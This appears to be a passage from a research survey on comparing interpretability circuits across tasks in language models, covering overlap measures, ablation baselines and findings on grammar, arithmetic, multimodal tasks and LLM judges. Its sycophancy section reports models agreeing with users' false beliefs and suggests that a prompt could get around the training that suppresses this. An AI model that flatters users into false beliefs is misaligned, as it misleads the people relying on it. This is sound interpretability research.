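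A more direct test is to keep or ablate only the part the two circuits share. If the shared part alone can do both tasks, the edges found in only one circuit may be unimportant. If ablating the shared part harms both tasks much more than ablating random components does, both tasks depend on it.

The shared part can look too weak if the circuits are noisy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared five conditions in Pythia-1.4b. The edges found in all five had only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, but adding edges found in three or four recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy. Researchers comparing two tasks could reduce this problem by extracting each task's circuit several times and keeping the edges that appear in most extractions before looking for shared ones.

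*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* compares the circuits a model uses to judge a text with a rating from 1 to 5 and with a label such as "yes" or "no". Zero-ablating the components that the two circuits share greatly reduced the accuracy of the ratings. To check whether this simply broke the model, the researchers also tested its factual knowledge and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random heads and MLP blocks.

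In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on medical questions fell from 78% to 48% after removing the shared part, but to 20% after removing random components. In Gemma-3-12B, it fell from 79% to 18% after removing the shared part and only to 56% after removing random components, so the shared part also supports factual knowledge in that model. The random control is uncertain because the researchers ran it only three times for each model. In Qwen2.5-14B, average accuracy on the medical questions after random ablation was 63%, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. Some random sets probably included an essential MLP block, which would make removing the shared part look harmless by comparison.

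## Unrelated tasks and variants of one task as points of comparison

Even circuits for unrelated tasks overlap far more than random circuits do, so almost any pair of tasks will exceed a random baseline. Circuits for two versions of the same task seldom match completely, so an overlap of 1 isn't a realistic maximum. Interpreting an overlap score therefore requires comparing it with the overlap between unrelated tasks and the overlap between versions of one task, both measured in the same model with the same method.

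### Ablating another task's circuit

Li and Subramani studied five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, evaluating true/false formulas, indirect object identification (IOI), a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a collection of school science questions. They extracted circuits from 1,000 prompts per task and measured accuracy on 200 others. A task's circuit contained everything that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the prompts.

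They then ablated circuits by setting their outputs to zero, and measured the loss of accuracy. Their specificity gap is the loss from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average loss from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. For example, if accuracy on addition falls by 60 points without its own circuit and by an average of 58 without another task's circuit, the gap is 2 points. To compute their specificity score, Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead ablate one circuit and compare the damage to different tasks.

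Li and Subramani did this both for whole components and for single MLP neurons. They also measured consistency, the share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

| Units and scoring method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
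| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

For components, ablating a task's own circuit did little more damage than ablating another task's circuit. The average gap of 5.4 points under RelP comes from the two Gemma 2 models, where it was above 13 points, while in the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

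The amount of ablation may explain part of this result. In Gemma 2, the EAP-IG circuits include most of the model's MLP blocks. Ablating one of these circuits probably leaves the model unable to do any of the six tasks, whichever task it came from, so the gap has to be close to zero. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. At 5% and above, nearly all component circuits did similar damage to every task. The gap for neurons also shrank in larger circuits, to 18.1 points under EAP-IG and 14.8 under RelP when they kept the top 30%.

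Neuron circuits are specific but describe a task poorly. The neurons that recur in at least half of a task's prompts make up about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt, so comparing two tasks by these neurons leaves out nearly everything the model uses on a given prompt. In IOI, ablating the recurring neurons did not lower accuracy.

Consistency can also change during training. In OLMo-2-1B, Li and Subramani looked at components that appeared in at least 95% of a task's prompts. At their peak in the first 32 billion tokens of training, these components made up 44% to 67% of a typical circuit, depending on the task. From about 400 billion tokens to the end of the main training run, they never made up more than 26%. A reference point from one version of a model may therefore not apply to a later one.

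### The part that circuits have in common

To find out where the damage comes from, Li and Subramani split each pair of component circuits into a shared core and two task-only sets, and ablated each set separately. For this test they kept only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit.

Ablating the shared core did the most damage in every task except addition. Ablating a task-only set generally harmed other tasks as much as its own. For IOI, true/false formulas and the colour question, it did little more damage than ablating the same number of random components of the same type. Li and Subramani suspect that the task-only components are either noise from the scoring method or parts that contribute to the task only in combination with others.

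Removing the components found only in a task's circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Whole components can therefore be specific to one task, which an average over six tasks can hide.

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits had 17 components in common: 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Li and Subramani examined where the heads attend from the end of the prompt, using 16 prompts per task:

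- Head 4.10 gave 76% of its attention to the marker that opens the text, so it may be doing little.
- Head 9.21 divided most of its attention between that marker and the body of the prompt. In the multiple-choice tasks, it attended to the answer labels more than about nine in ten heads did.
- Head 15.18 gave 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, including 34% to the digits in addition and 47% to the names in IOI.

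The attention pattern of head 15.18 fits either a single function, fetching the items the task is about, or two functions, fetching numbers in one task and names in another. Li and Subramani did not analyse the 14 MLP blocks, so the largest part of the core remains unexplained.

### Neurons and sparse features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature has one meaning, so circuits made of features might be consistent and specific.

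Li and Subramani tested feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B, using about 16,000 features for each of its 26 layers. The specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for feature circuits, 29.7% for neuron circuits and −0.2% for component circuits. On average, the features in a task's circuit made up 17.3% of a prompt's circuit, compared with 9.4% for neurons and at least 91% for components. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition, where the share was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The main advantage of feature circuits was that they were smaller, with an average of 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons in the average neuron circuit.

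The IOI results help explain the low consistency. The task's circuit contained 256 features, but ablating all of them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If the prompts for two tasks share a template, the tasks' feature circuits could overlap for that reason alone.

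These results cover only one model. The autoencoders also left between 6% and 53% of the variation in the activations unexplained, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani kept this remainder fixed during ablation, so the ablation did not affect any computation in it.

### General machinery or real reuse

One possible explanation for the large overlap between component circuits is that the shared parts do general work that nearly any task needs. MLP blocks, for example, may convert tokens into a usable form or supply stored knowledge. A block can also hold many features at once, so two tasks may use the same block for different things. If so, the overlap between addition and a science question would not be evidence that they share an algorithm.

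The reuse may instead be real and useful, a possibility Li and Subramani also consider. Training may favour operations that serve many tasks, such as finding an item earlier in the prompt, and this could help models generalise. The shared core would then be worth studying in its own right.

Ablation can't distinguish these readings, because removing the core would damage every task under both. Telling them apart requires testing what the core does. For example, when Merullo and colleagues repaired GPT-2 Medium's colour-naming circuit, they used the IOI circuit to predict how the mover heads would respond. Even if all six tasks do reuse the same operation, that doesn't make any two of them especially similar.

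Another approach is to remove the general computation before comparing tasks. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for paths in GPT-2 small in *Skill Path*. One of their examples is the prompt "Generate a question with a", which the model continues with "question" by repeating an earlier pattern. For each prompt, they extract three circuits: one from the original text, one from a background text altered to remove the skill, and one from the last token alone. A path counts towards the skill only if it is in the first circuit and in neither of the others. Its score is the share of prompts for which this is true.

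Removing the paths selected this way changed the model's output on almost every sample, while removing 500 random paths had a much smaller effect. But the subtraction also discards any path required for the skill if the model uses it for the background text too. Subtracting the frequencies of information-flow routes had the same drawback. The remaining paths can't reproduce the model's output on their own, so researchers can't check their faithfulness in the usual way.

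### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

Faithfulness also needs a reference point, because a single circuit can be faithful to two tasks that work differently. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this with IOI, addition, continuing a repeated list of names, and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt lists the object in each lettered box and then names one box, and the model has to supply the object in it.

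They used EAP-IG to extract circuits with 5% of the model's edges, first from 600 prompts for one task and then from 600 prompts divided equally between two tasks. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
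| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Rai and colleagues ran this comparison on ten combinations of model and task pair. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both tasks, while single-task circuits tested on the other task scored below 0.30 in 13 of 20 cases.

The mixed circuit is mostly a combination of the two separate ones. In the example above, 28% of its edges were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. All three circuits have the same number of edges, so the mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges, yet it is just as faithful on addition. So more than half of the addition circuit was not needed in this setting, although an overlap figure would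 include all of it.

A mixed circuit can be faithful to a task that supplies less than half of the prompts. When IOI prompts made up 30% of a mixture with list continuation in GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of a dedicated IOI circuit. At 40%, it matched the dedicated circuit. Finding one faithful circuit for the pooled prompts of two tasks therefore does not show that the tasks share a mechanism.

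With EAP scores instead of EAP-IG, the effect appeared in seven of nine mixtures. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding. Patching every edge directly, which was practical only in GPT-2 small, gave the same pattern as EAP-IG.

These experiments also give a rough first reference point for edges. Under EAP-IG, between 24% and 41% of a mixed circuit's edges were in both single-task circuits. Since all the circuits are the same size, the two single-task circuits must have a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.14 at the low end of that range and 0.26 at the high end, compared with about 0.03 for random circuits of this size. The highest figure was for IOI and entity binding in Llama. Both tasks end by copying a word from the prompt, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.50 on IOI, so the two are not fully unrelated. Using several unrelated tasks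 as a reference point is safer than relying on one.

### Versions of the same task

For the second reference point, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 versions of their four tasks. Some changed the difficulty, for example by adding a third person to IOI. Others changed the wording, the order of the names or the position of the item in question, or replaced names with labels such as "Person X". The researchers compared only versions that differed in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across three models.

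A circuit failed to transfer if, on the other version, it scored lower than that version's own circuit by more than a noise threshold. The threshold was the 95th percentile of the difference between a circuit's scores on two resamples of the test prompts, across 2,000 such pairs.

| | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
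| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a list | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |
| Median Jaccard overlap (edges) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The clearest case of one-way transfer comes from a task in which the model had to recall what was in one of eight boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth had an overlap of 0.41. All the circuits had the same number of edges, so a difference in size can't explain why transfer worked in only one direction.

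The counts probably exaggerate how often versions use different mechanisms. The median threshold was 5.6 percentage points, and for addition it was as low as 1.3, so a small shortfall could count as a failure. The threshold also accounts only for variation from the choice of test prompts. Méloux and colleagues showed that resampling the prompts used to find a circuit can change the circuit considerably, which may explain some of the failures. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals are weak evidence about tasks in general.

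Edge overlap did not distinguish pairs that transferred both ways from pairs that transferred one way. It tended to be higher for versions of one task than the lower bound of 0.14 to 0.26 for different tasks. The true overlap for different tasks could be higher than that bound, because the two single-task circuits may share edges that are not in the mixed circuit.

Comparing variants of one task with path patching can give a second, much higher reference point. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) applied the method to two variants of IOI in GPT-2 small. One repeats the receiver's name as well as the giver's, and the other mentions the receiver a third time. The simple rule of discarding the repeated name should fail on both, yet the circuits for the original task and both variants contained the same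 26 heads. The original circuit had 110 edges and the new ones had 120 and 130, with edge overlaps with the original of 92% and 85%.

The original circuit also did better than the full model on the new prompts, with faithfulness scores of 1.285 and 2.586, while the circuits found on those prompts scored 0.765 and 0.778. Nainani and colleagues attribute the high scores to the ablation procedure and call the effect S2 hacking, after the second mention of the subject (the giver). The circuit probably keeps the repetition signal for the giver while the ablation erases the one for the receiver, which makes the circuit's task easier than the full model's. A transfer score far above 1 can therefore mean that the test has changed the task.

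In contrast, none of the seven pairs of IOI versions that Rai and colleagues tested in GPT-2 small transferred both ways, though one of their versions also repeats both names. The two studies searched for circuits differently, so researchers can't use a reference point from one method to judge an overlap measured with another.

The model also needs to be able to do both versions of the task. Across the 13 models that de Varda and colleagues studied, the overlap between the neuron circuits for sums in digits and sums in English words correlated at 0.75 with accuracy on the sums in words. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and 0.47 for Italian, though the Italian one was not statistically significant. Overlap may therefore be low because the model fails at one version, which would make the second reference point too low.

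Scoring parts by their effect on the right answer also causes a problem when the model usually gets the answer wrong, because this method finds the parts that would have produced the right answer instead of those that produced the model's answer. De Varda and colleagues avoid this by measuring each neuron's effect on the answer the model gives.

### Grouping prompts before looking for a circuit

A task may contain several mechanisms without the researcher knowing where the boundaries are. Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before extracting circuits:

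1. Score every edge for each prompt, and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
2. Compress the resulting pattern to 20 numbers per prompt, and group prompts with similar numbers.
3. Extract a separate circuit from each group.

In one experiment on GPT-2 small, prompts from indirect object identification (IOI) and list continuation were pooled without task labels. The grouping method divided them into seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. Circuits from the list groups were faithful on list prompts but scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and circuits from the IOI groups showed the reverse pattern. Random groups contained prompts from both tasks, and their circuits worked on both.

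The method was less reliable between versions of the same task. For the seven pairs of versions that did not transfer in either direction, the method kept the two versions in separate groups. The circuits also divided clearly by version in four of these pairs, while random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

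Grouping prompts could help in comparing two tasks, because the tasks might share a mechanism on only some of the prompts. An average over all prompts would then give a moderate overlap that describes none of them well. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses, because prompts with different attribution patterns may still rely on the same mechanism.

### Placing a pair between the reference points

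Once both reference points are available, one can calculate where a pair of tasks falls between them:

position = (pair's overlap − overlap of unrelated tasks) ÷ (overlap of versions − overlap of unrelated tasks)

A position of 0 means the two tasks share no more than unrelated tasks do, and 1 means they share as much as versions of one task. For example, a pair with an overlap of 0.40 has a position of 0.57 if unrelated tasks have an overlap of 0.20 and versions of one task 0.55, but only 0.04 if those reference points are 0.38 and 0.90. Both reference points vary from case to case, so their ranges should be reported with the result.

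The calculation is useless when unrelated tasks and variants of one task have similar overlaps, which depends on whether the circuits are compared by component or by neuron. In Li and Subramani, the two ARC tasks are the closest to being versions of one task. At the component level, their circuits had overlaps between 0.76 and 0.96. But in the Gemma 2 models, EAP-IG circuits for any two tasks had overlaps between 0.62 and 1.00, and the circuits for IOI and true/false formulas were identical. We could therefore learn almost nothing from a component-level overlap of 0.8. At the neuron level, the ARC pair had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.56, and no other pair exceeded 0.19, so an overlap of 0.3 would be informative.

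It is useful to report overlap for more than one kind of unit, because components recur reliably across prompts but may not distinguish one task from another, while neurons distinguish tasks better but only a few recur. If two tasks look similar at the component level but no more similar than unrelated tasks at the neuron level, the model may be using the same MLP blocks for different purposes. The neuron result alone can't establish this, because the relevant neurons might vary from prompt to prompt within each task.

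The same approach applies to the 78% overlap between IOI and colour naming in GPT-2 Medium. The two control tasks give the lower reference point. The closest evidence for the upper one comes from GPT-2 small, where path patching found the same heads in all three versions of IOI. That suggests an upper reference point close to 100% for this method, though in a smaller model.

### Shared answer format

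Two tasks can share components because they require the same kind of answer. In Li and Subramani, the colour question and the ARC questions have little in common except that the model must choose a labelled option. Under RelP, their component circuits overlapped by 0.46 to 0.86, compared with an average of about 0.38 for all pairs of tasks. The shared head 9.21, which attends to answer labels, could contribute to such an overlap.

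*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* illustrates how hard it is to separate the answer from the reasoning. The researchers gave Pythia-410M long strings of symbols with varying numbers of Bs and Cs, and selected eight heads through which these counts affected the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They then tested the heads on a task in ordinary language, in which the model read 16 reports such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed" and had to say whether one state had more support than the other.

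| Heads ablated | Loss of accuracy on the reports |
|---|---|
| Eight heads selected on the reports | 15.2 points |
| Eight heads selected on the symbols | 8.2 points |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.8 points |

The heads selected on symbols clearly matter for the reports, but they might only help the model output "yes" or "no". The study intervened only at the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so it may have favoured heads that help produce that answer.

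The study also repeated its selection of heads with different answer words but the same strings of symbols. The heads first selected with "various" and "successful" as the possible answers had a Jaccard overlap of 0.61 with those selected for "yes" and "no", 0.39 with those for "A" and "B", and 0.24 with those for "cat" and "dog". Ablating the original heads still removed 38% of the effect of the symbol counts on the choice between "cat" and "dog", compared with 64% for the heads selected for that pair. Changing only the answer words can therefore make two tasks look less alike.

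To control for overlap caused by answer format, the unrelated tasks should require the same kind of answer as the two tasks being compared. If two reasoning tasks both end in "yes" or "no", a third task with the same answers but unrelated content shows how much overlap the format alone can produce. The researcher can also rewrite one of the two tasks to ask for different answer words. If much of the overlap disappears, that part probably came from producing the answer. If the overlap remains well above the overlap with unrelated tasks, the two tasks are more likely to share earlier steps.

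## Findings in larger models and other domains

Most comparisons in models with billions of parameters use EAP-IG or a similar gradient estimate instead of path patching. They cover a wider range of tasks than the GPT-2 studies, including grammar, arithmetic, questions about pictures, and agreeing with a user's mistakes. Few of them measure overlap both between unrelated tasks and between versions of the same task, so their overlap figures are hard to compare with one another.

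### Grammar and other abilities

Some neuroscientists hold that the human brain has a language network that responds to grammar and word meaning but not to mathematics or reasoning. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, published in a journal in March 2026, looked for a similar division in language models. It compared formal tasks, which only require getting the language right, with functional tasks, which require reasoning, knowledge or keeping track of a situation.

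The five formal tasks were subject–verb agreement, gendered pronouns, hypernymy, the singular and plural of invented words, and negative polarity items (words such as "ever", which need a negative or similar context). The five functional tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), Colored Objects, greater-than, naming capitals, and recalling which object is in which box. The researchers used EAP-IG on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3 8B and OLMo 7B. For each task, they took the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness.

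| Pair of tasks | Median edge overlap (Jaccard) | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

These overlaps are well above chance. The average circuit for Colored Objects contained 3% of the model's edges, and two random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.015. But the formal tasks overlapped with each other only slightly more than with functional tasks, so the circuits don't form a single language network.

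A few related tasks overlapped more. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43. IOI, Colored Objects and the box task had an average overlap of 0.27, which suggests that the similarity between IOI and Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium extends to larger models. This average can't be compared directly with the 78% overlap in GPT-2 Medium, because it counts edges instead of heads.

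Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, and nearly all the edges common to every circuit ran from one MLP block to another. When the researchers excluded this "MLP backbone", the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. To check whether the functional circuits overlapped with the formal ones merely because the functional prompts were written in sentences, they added two tasks without sentences: sums written in symbols and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with the formal circuits.

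Testing each task's circuit on other tasks gives more support for a division between formal and functional tasks. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits worked on them, the formal tasks clustered together, apart from the functional ones. The same happened with circuits made of whole components or single neurons. However, the scores behind this grouping are low. A typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task, so most of what each task needs lies outside the other's circuit.

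Other studies suggest that grammar may involve several mechanisms, each covering a family of related constructions. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, report sharing between types of agreement. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) used activation patching and found a shared mechanism for filler-gap dependencies, as in "What did Mary buy?", where "what" stands for the missing object of "buy". The mechanism was in the early to middle layers, and manipulating its components improved the models' judgments of which sentences are acceptable. The study found no unified mechanism for negative polarity items. If grammar does involve several mechanisms, the result of comparing two grammar tasks depends heavily on which two the researcher picks.

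### Arithmetic in digits and words

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* compared ten tasks in three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B. Arithmetic and language tasks usually differ in several ways at once, including the symbols in the prompt and the kind of answer. The study therefore included pairs of tasks that hold some of these fixed:

| Pair of tasks | What stays the same | What changes |
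|---|---|---|
| Calculating 2 * 1 + 3, and calculating "two times one plus three" | The calculation | The vocabulary of the prompt and answer |
| Calculating 2 * 1 + 3, and writing it out in words | The formula in the prompt | Whether the model has to calculate |
| Finding the first operation in 6 + 2 * 5, and finding the head word of the innermost phrase in "many students study" | The need to work out which parts belong together | Whether the material is arithmetic or language |

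The spelling-out task tests whether circuits look alike just because both prompts contain numbers and operators. Arithmetic and language are most likely to share a mechanism in the parsing tasks, because both require the model to find a nested structure. In "many students study", the first two words form a phrase headed by "students", while in "students often study", the last two form a phrase headed by "study".

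These are the cross-task faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B, before dividing by the score of the tested task's own circuit. Each circuit contains the top 2.5% of edges.

| Circuit | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Writing out a formula | First operation | Head word | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
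| Writing out a formula | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| First operation | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Head word | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The circuits for sums in digits and sums in words are nearly interchangeable, so the vocabulary makes little difference to which edges the model needs. De Varda and colleagues found low overlap between the same two formats, but they compared single neurons, in models that did much worse on sums in words. Qwen3-8B solves 91% of these sums in digits and 77% in words.

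The spelling-out control gives a less clear result. Writing out a formula requires no calculation, yet the circuit for it scores 0.48 on sums, 80% of the sums circuit's own score. The sums circuit scores only 0.40 on writing out formulas, compared with 0.98 for the formula circuit. The formula circuit's unneeded edges, mentioned earlier, may explain part of this.

Arithmetic and language also separate more clearly in one direction than in the other. The sums circuits fail completely on subject–verb agreement, but the agreement circuit scores 0.24 on sums, 40% of the sums circuit's own score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hypernymy circuit reaches 59% of the sums circuit's score. These language circuits may contain edges that almost every task needs. The study reports no random circuits for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the transfer such edges explain.

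The two parsing circuits transferred poorly in all five models, with scores between −0.04 and 0.26, which is evidence against a shared parser. However, the subject–verb agreement circuit did better on the first-operation task than the head-word circuit, even though agreement is unrelated to the order of operations. This suggests that the first-operation score partly measures something other than parsing. The sums circuit also doesn't fully solve the first-operation task. The researchers suggest that the models may do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of parsing the formula step by step, in which case arithmetic would have no parser to share with language.

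In Qwen3-8B, the broad separation also held with the top 5% of edges and with the smallest circuits that reached 85% faithfulness. The study reports results at these other circuit sizes only for this model.

### Numbers and months

Two tasks may involve the same abstract operation on different words. *Interpreting Shared Circuits for Ordered Sequence Prediction in a Large Language Model* (Lan and Barez, 2023) examines how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. The items appear in ordinary text, such as a list of people born in February, March and April. The corrupted prompts replace the items with random ones of a similar type, so "1 2 3" might become "8 1 4". This removes the order but keeps the information that the items are numbers.

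Lan and Barez first removed components one at a time by replacing their activations with averages over corrupted prompts, and kept a component if removing it lowered performance below 80% of the full model's. They swept backwards and forwards through the layers until they could remove nothing more. They then used path patching to test the connections between the remaining components. Removing components first leaves far fewer connections to patch.

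They tested each circuit on all three tasks and included the IOI circuit as an unrelated control. The score is the circuit's logit difference between the correct answer and the wrong one, which is the last item in the sequence, divided by the full model's logit difference.

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
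| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| IOI | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The number-word circuit contains every head in the numeral circuit except one, which explains why it works on numerals while the numeral circuit does much worse on number words. Both number circuits do better on months than the months circuit does. This can happen because the search is for a small circuit that passes 80%, not for the best-performing one. The negative scores mean that the IOI circuit is slightly more likely to repeat the last item than to give the next one.

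All three sequence circuits contain heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1, and removing these heads greatly reduces performance. Lan and Barez found several circuits with similar performance for each task. The most important heads appeared in most of these circuits, so the finding that the tasks share heads is more reliable than the exact boundaries of the circuits. A single control task is limited evidence, but it shows that not every faithful circuit in GPT-2 small can continue a sequence.

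### The same task in text and images

Nikankin and colleagues compared text and image versions of the same questions on Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. The tasks were counting objects, doing arithmetic, ordering objects in a scene, recalling facts about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. The team scored heads and neurons with a version of EAP-IG and took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%.

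The text circuits contained 7% of the components on average and the image circuits 15%. To allow for this difference, the researchers compared each overlap with that of random circuits of the same sizes:

adjusted overlap = (measured overlap − random overlap) ÷ (1 − random overlap)

The table shows these overlaps alongside the results of swapping parts of the circuits between versions, with an equal number of random components as a baseline.

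| Part of the prompt | Average adjusted overlap | Effect of exchanging the parts |
|---|---|---|
| The picture or text itself | Near zero | Faithfulness falls to the random baseline |
| The question | 12% | Little change |
| The last position, where the model answers | 38% | Little change |

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components perform the same function at the last two stages. The few shared components may instead perform most of the computation, so that exchanging the rest makes little difference. Exchanging only the components that the two versions don't share would help distinguish these explanations.

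The two versions seem to differ mainly in the processing of the picture itself. The activations for a picture become more similar to those for the matching text, but mostly in later layers, after information from them has already passed to other positions. The researchers therefore copied the later activations back into earlier layers, which raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about a third of the gap with text.

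Because extra processing alone might have helped, the researchers did the same with text prompts, where the gain was smaller in 79% of cases. They also chose the layers that worked best, which may account for some of the improvement. Even so, comparing circuits led to an intervention that worked, as it did when Merullo and colleagues repaired colour naming in GPT-2 Medium.

### Sycophancy and lying

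When a sycophantic model agrees with a user's false belief, it may have failed to detect the error, or it may agree despite internal signals that mark the belief as wrong. Pandey tried to distinguish these cases by comparing sycophancy with related tasks in twelve open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters from five companies.

In the sycophancy prompts, a user answers a trivia question and asks whether the answer is correct. In a second task, the model judges whether such an answer is true or false. Pandey calls this second task "factual lying", although the model only evaluates a claim. In a third task, the prompt tells the model to lie.

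Pandey sets four criteria for a shared circuit:

1. The head ranks near the top for both tasks, using different trivia questions for each. The ranking measures how much the head's average output differs between right and wrong answers.
2. The head's output changes in a similar direction in both tasks.
3. Patching confirms that the heads affect the answer.
4. The heads matter for the model's behaviour. Pandey assesses this separately, because in the largest models the shared heads were sufficient to influence the answer but not uniquely necessary.

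Across the models, sycophancy and true/false judgments shared 40% to 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. One control suggests that the overlap depends on judging correctness. In Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy shared 13 of its top 15 heads with another task that required judging an answer, but only five with one that did not.

The first criterion involves no intervention, so a head can meet it without affecting the answer. When Pandey ranked heads by activation patching, the two tasks shared 10 of the top 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The original ranking had shown a 66% overlap in Llama-3.1-8B.

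The strongest evidence of shared connections comes from path patching. Across 275 edges in Gemma-2-2B, the effects in the sycophancy and true/false tasks correlated at 0.993. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, the correlations among the three tasks were at least 0.988. A few edges with very large effects can produce correlations this high, so these results mainly show that the tasks share their strongest connections.

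Ablation shows that the two tasks depend on the shared heads in different ways. Setting these heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true/false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore help this model resist a mistaken user, but it can judge facts without them. In Qwen3-8B, removing the shared heads instead reduced agreement by 61 percentage points. Accuracy on true/false questions was 50% both before and after, no better than guessing, so we can't tell from it whether factual judgment survived.

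Pandey tested sufficiency by putting the shared heads' activations from clean runs into corrupted ones, and necessity by replacing their outputs with averages:

| Model | Effect restored by the shared heads | Effect lost without them |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 19.4% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.1% | −5.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.2% | −20.1% |

Random heads restored at most 1%. In the two 70B models, removing the shared heads did not cause the expected loss, which Pandey attributes to other parts of the model taking over. "Sufficient" means less here than in most circuit research, because restoring 13% of an effect is far below the 85% faithfulness that Hanna and colleagues required. Other tests gave larger effects. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B raised agreement by 27 percentage points, but this changes the whole stream, not only what the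 shared heads write to it.

The same heads can carry different information for opinions and for factual errors. Many of the heads that ranked near the top for factual errors also did so for agreement with opinions on questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. But the changes in the residual stream were nearly perpendicular in the two cases. Removing the shared heads had small effects on agreement with opinions, and these went in opposite directions in different models.

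The same heads can also persist while behaviour changes. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same base weights but different later training. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39% in Llama-3.1 to 3.5% in Llama-3.3, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 of the top 72. Pandey's interpretation is that the training suppresses the behaviour without removing the signal that an answer is wrong. If so, a prompt that gets around the training might bring the behaviour back.

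### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade the outputs of another, but the grade can depend on the answer format. Gemma-3-12B rated two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* investigated whether the model forms the same judgment in both formats and differs only in how it converts that judgment into an answer.

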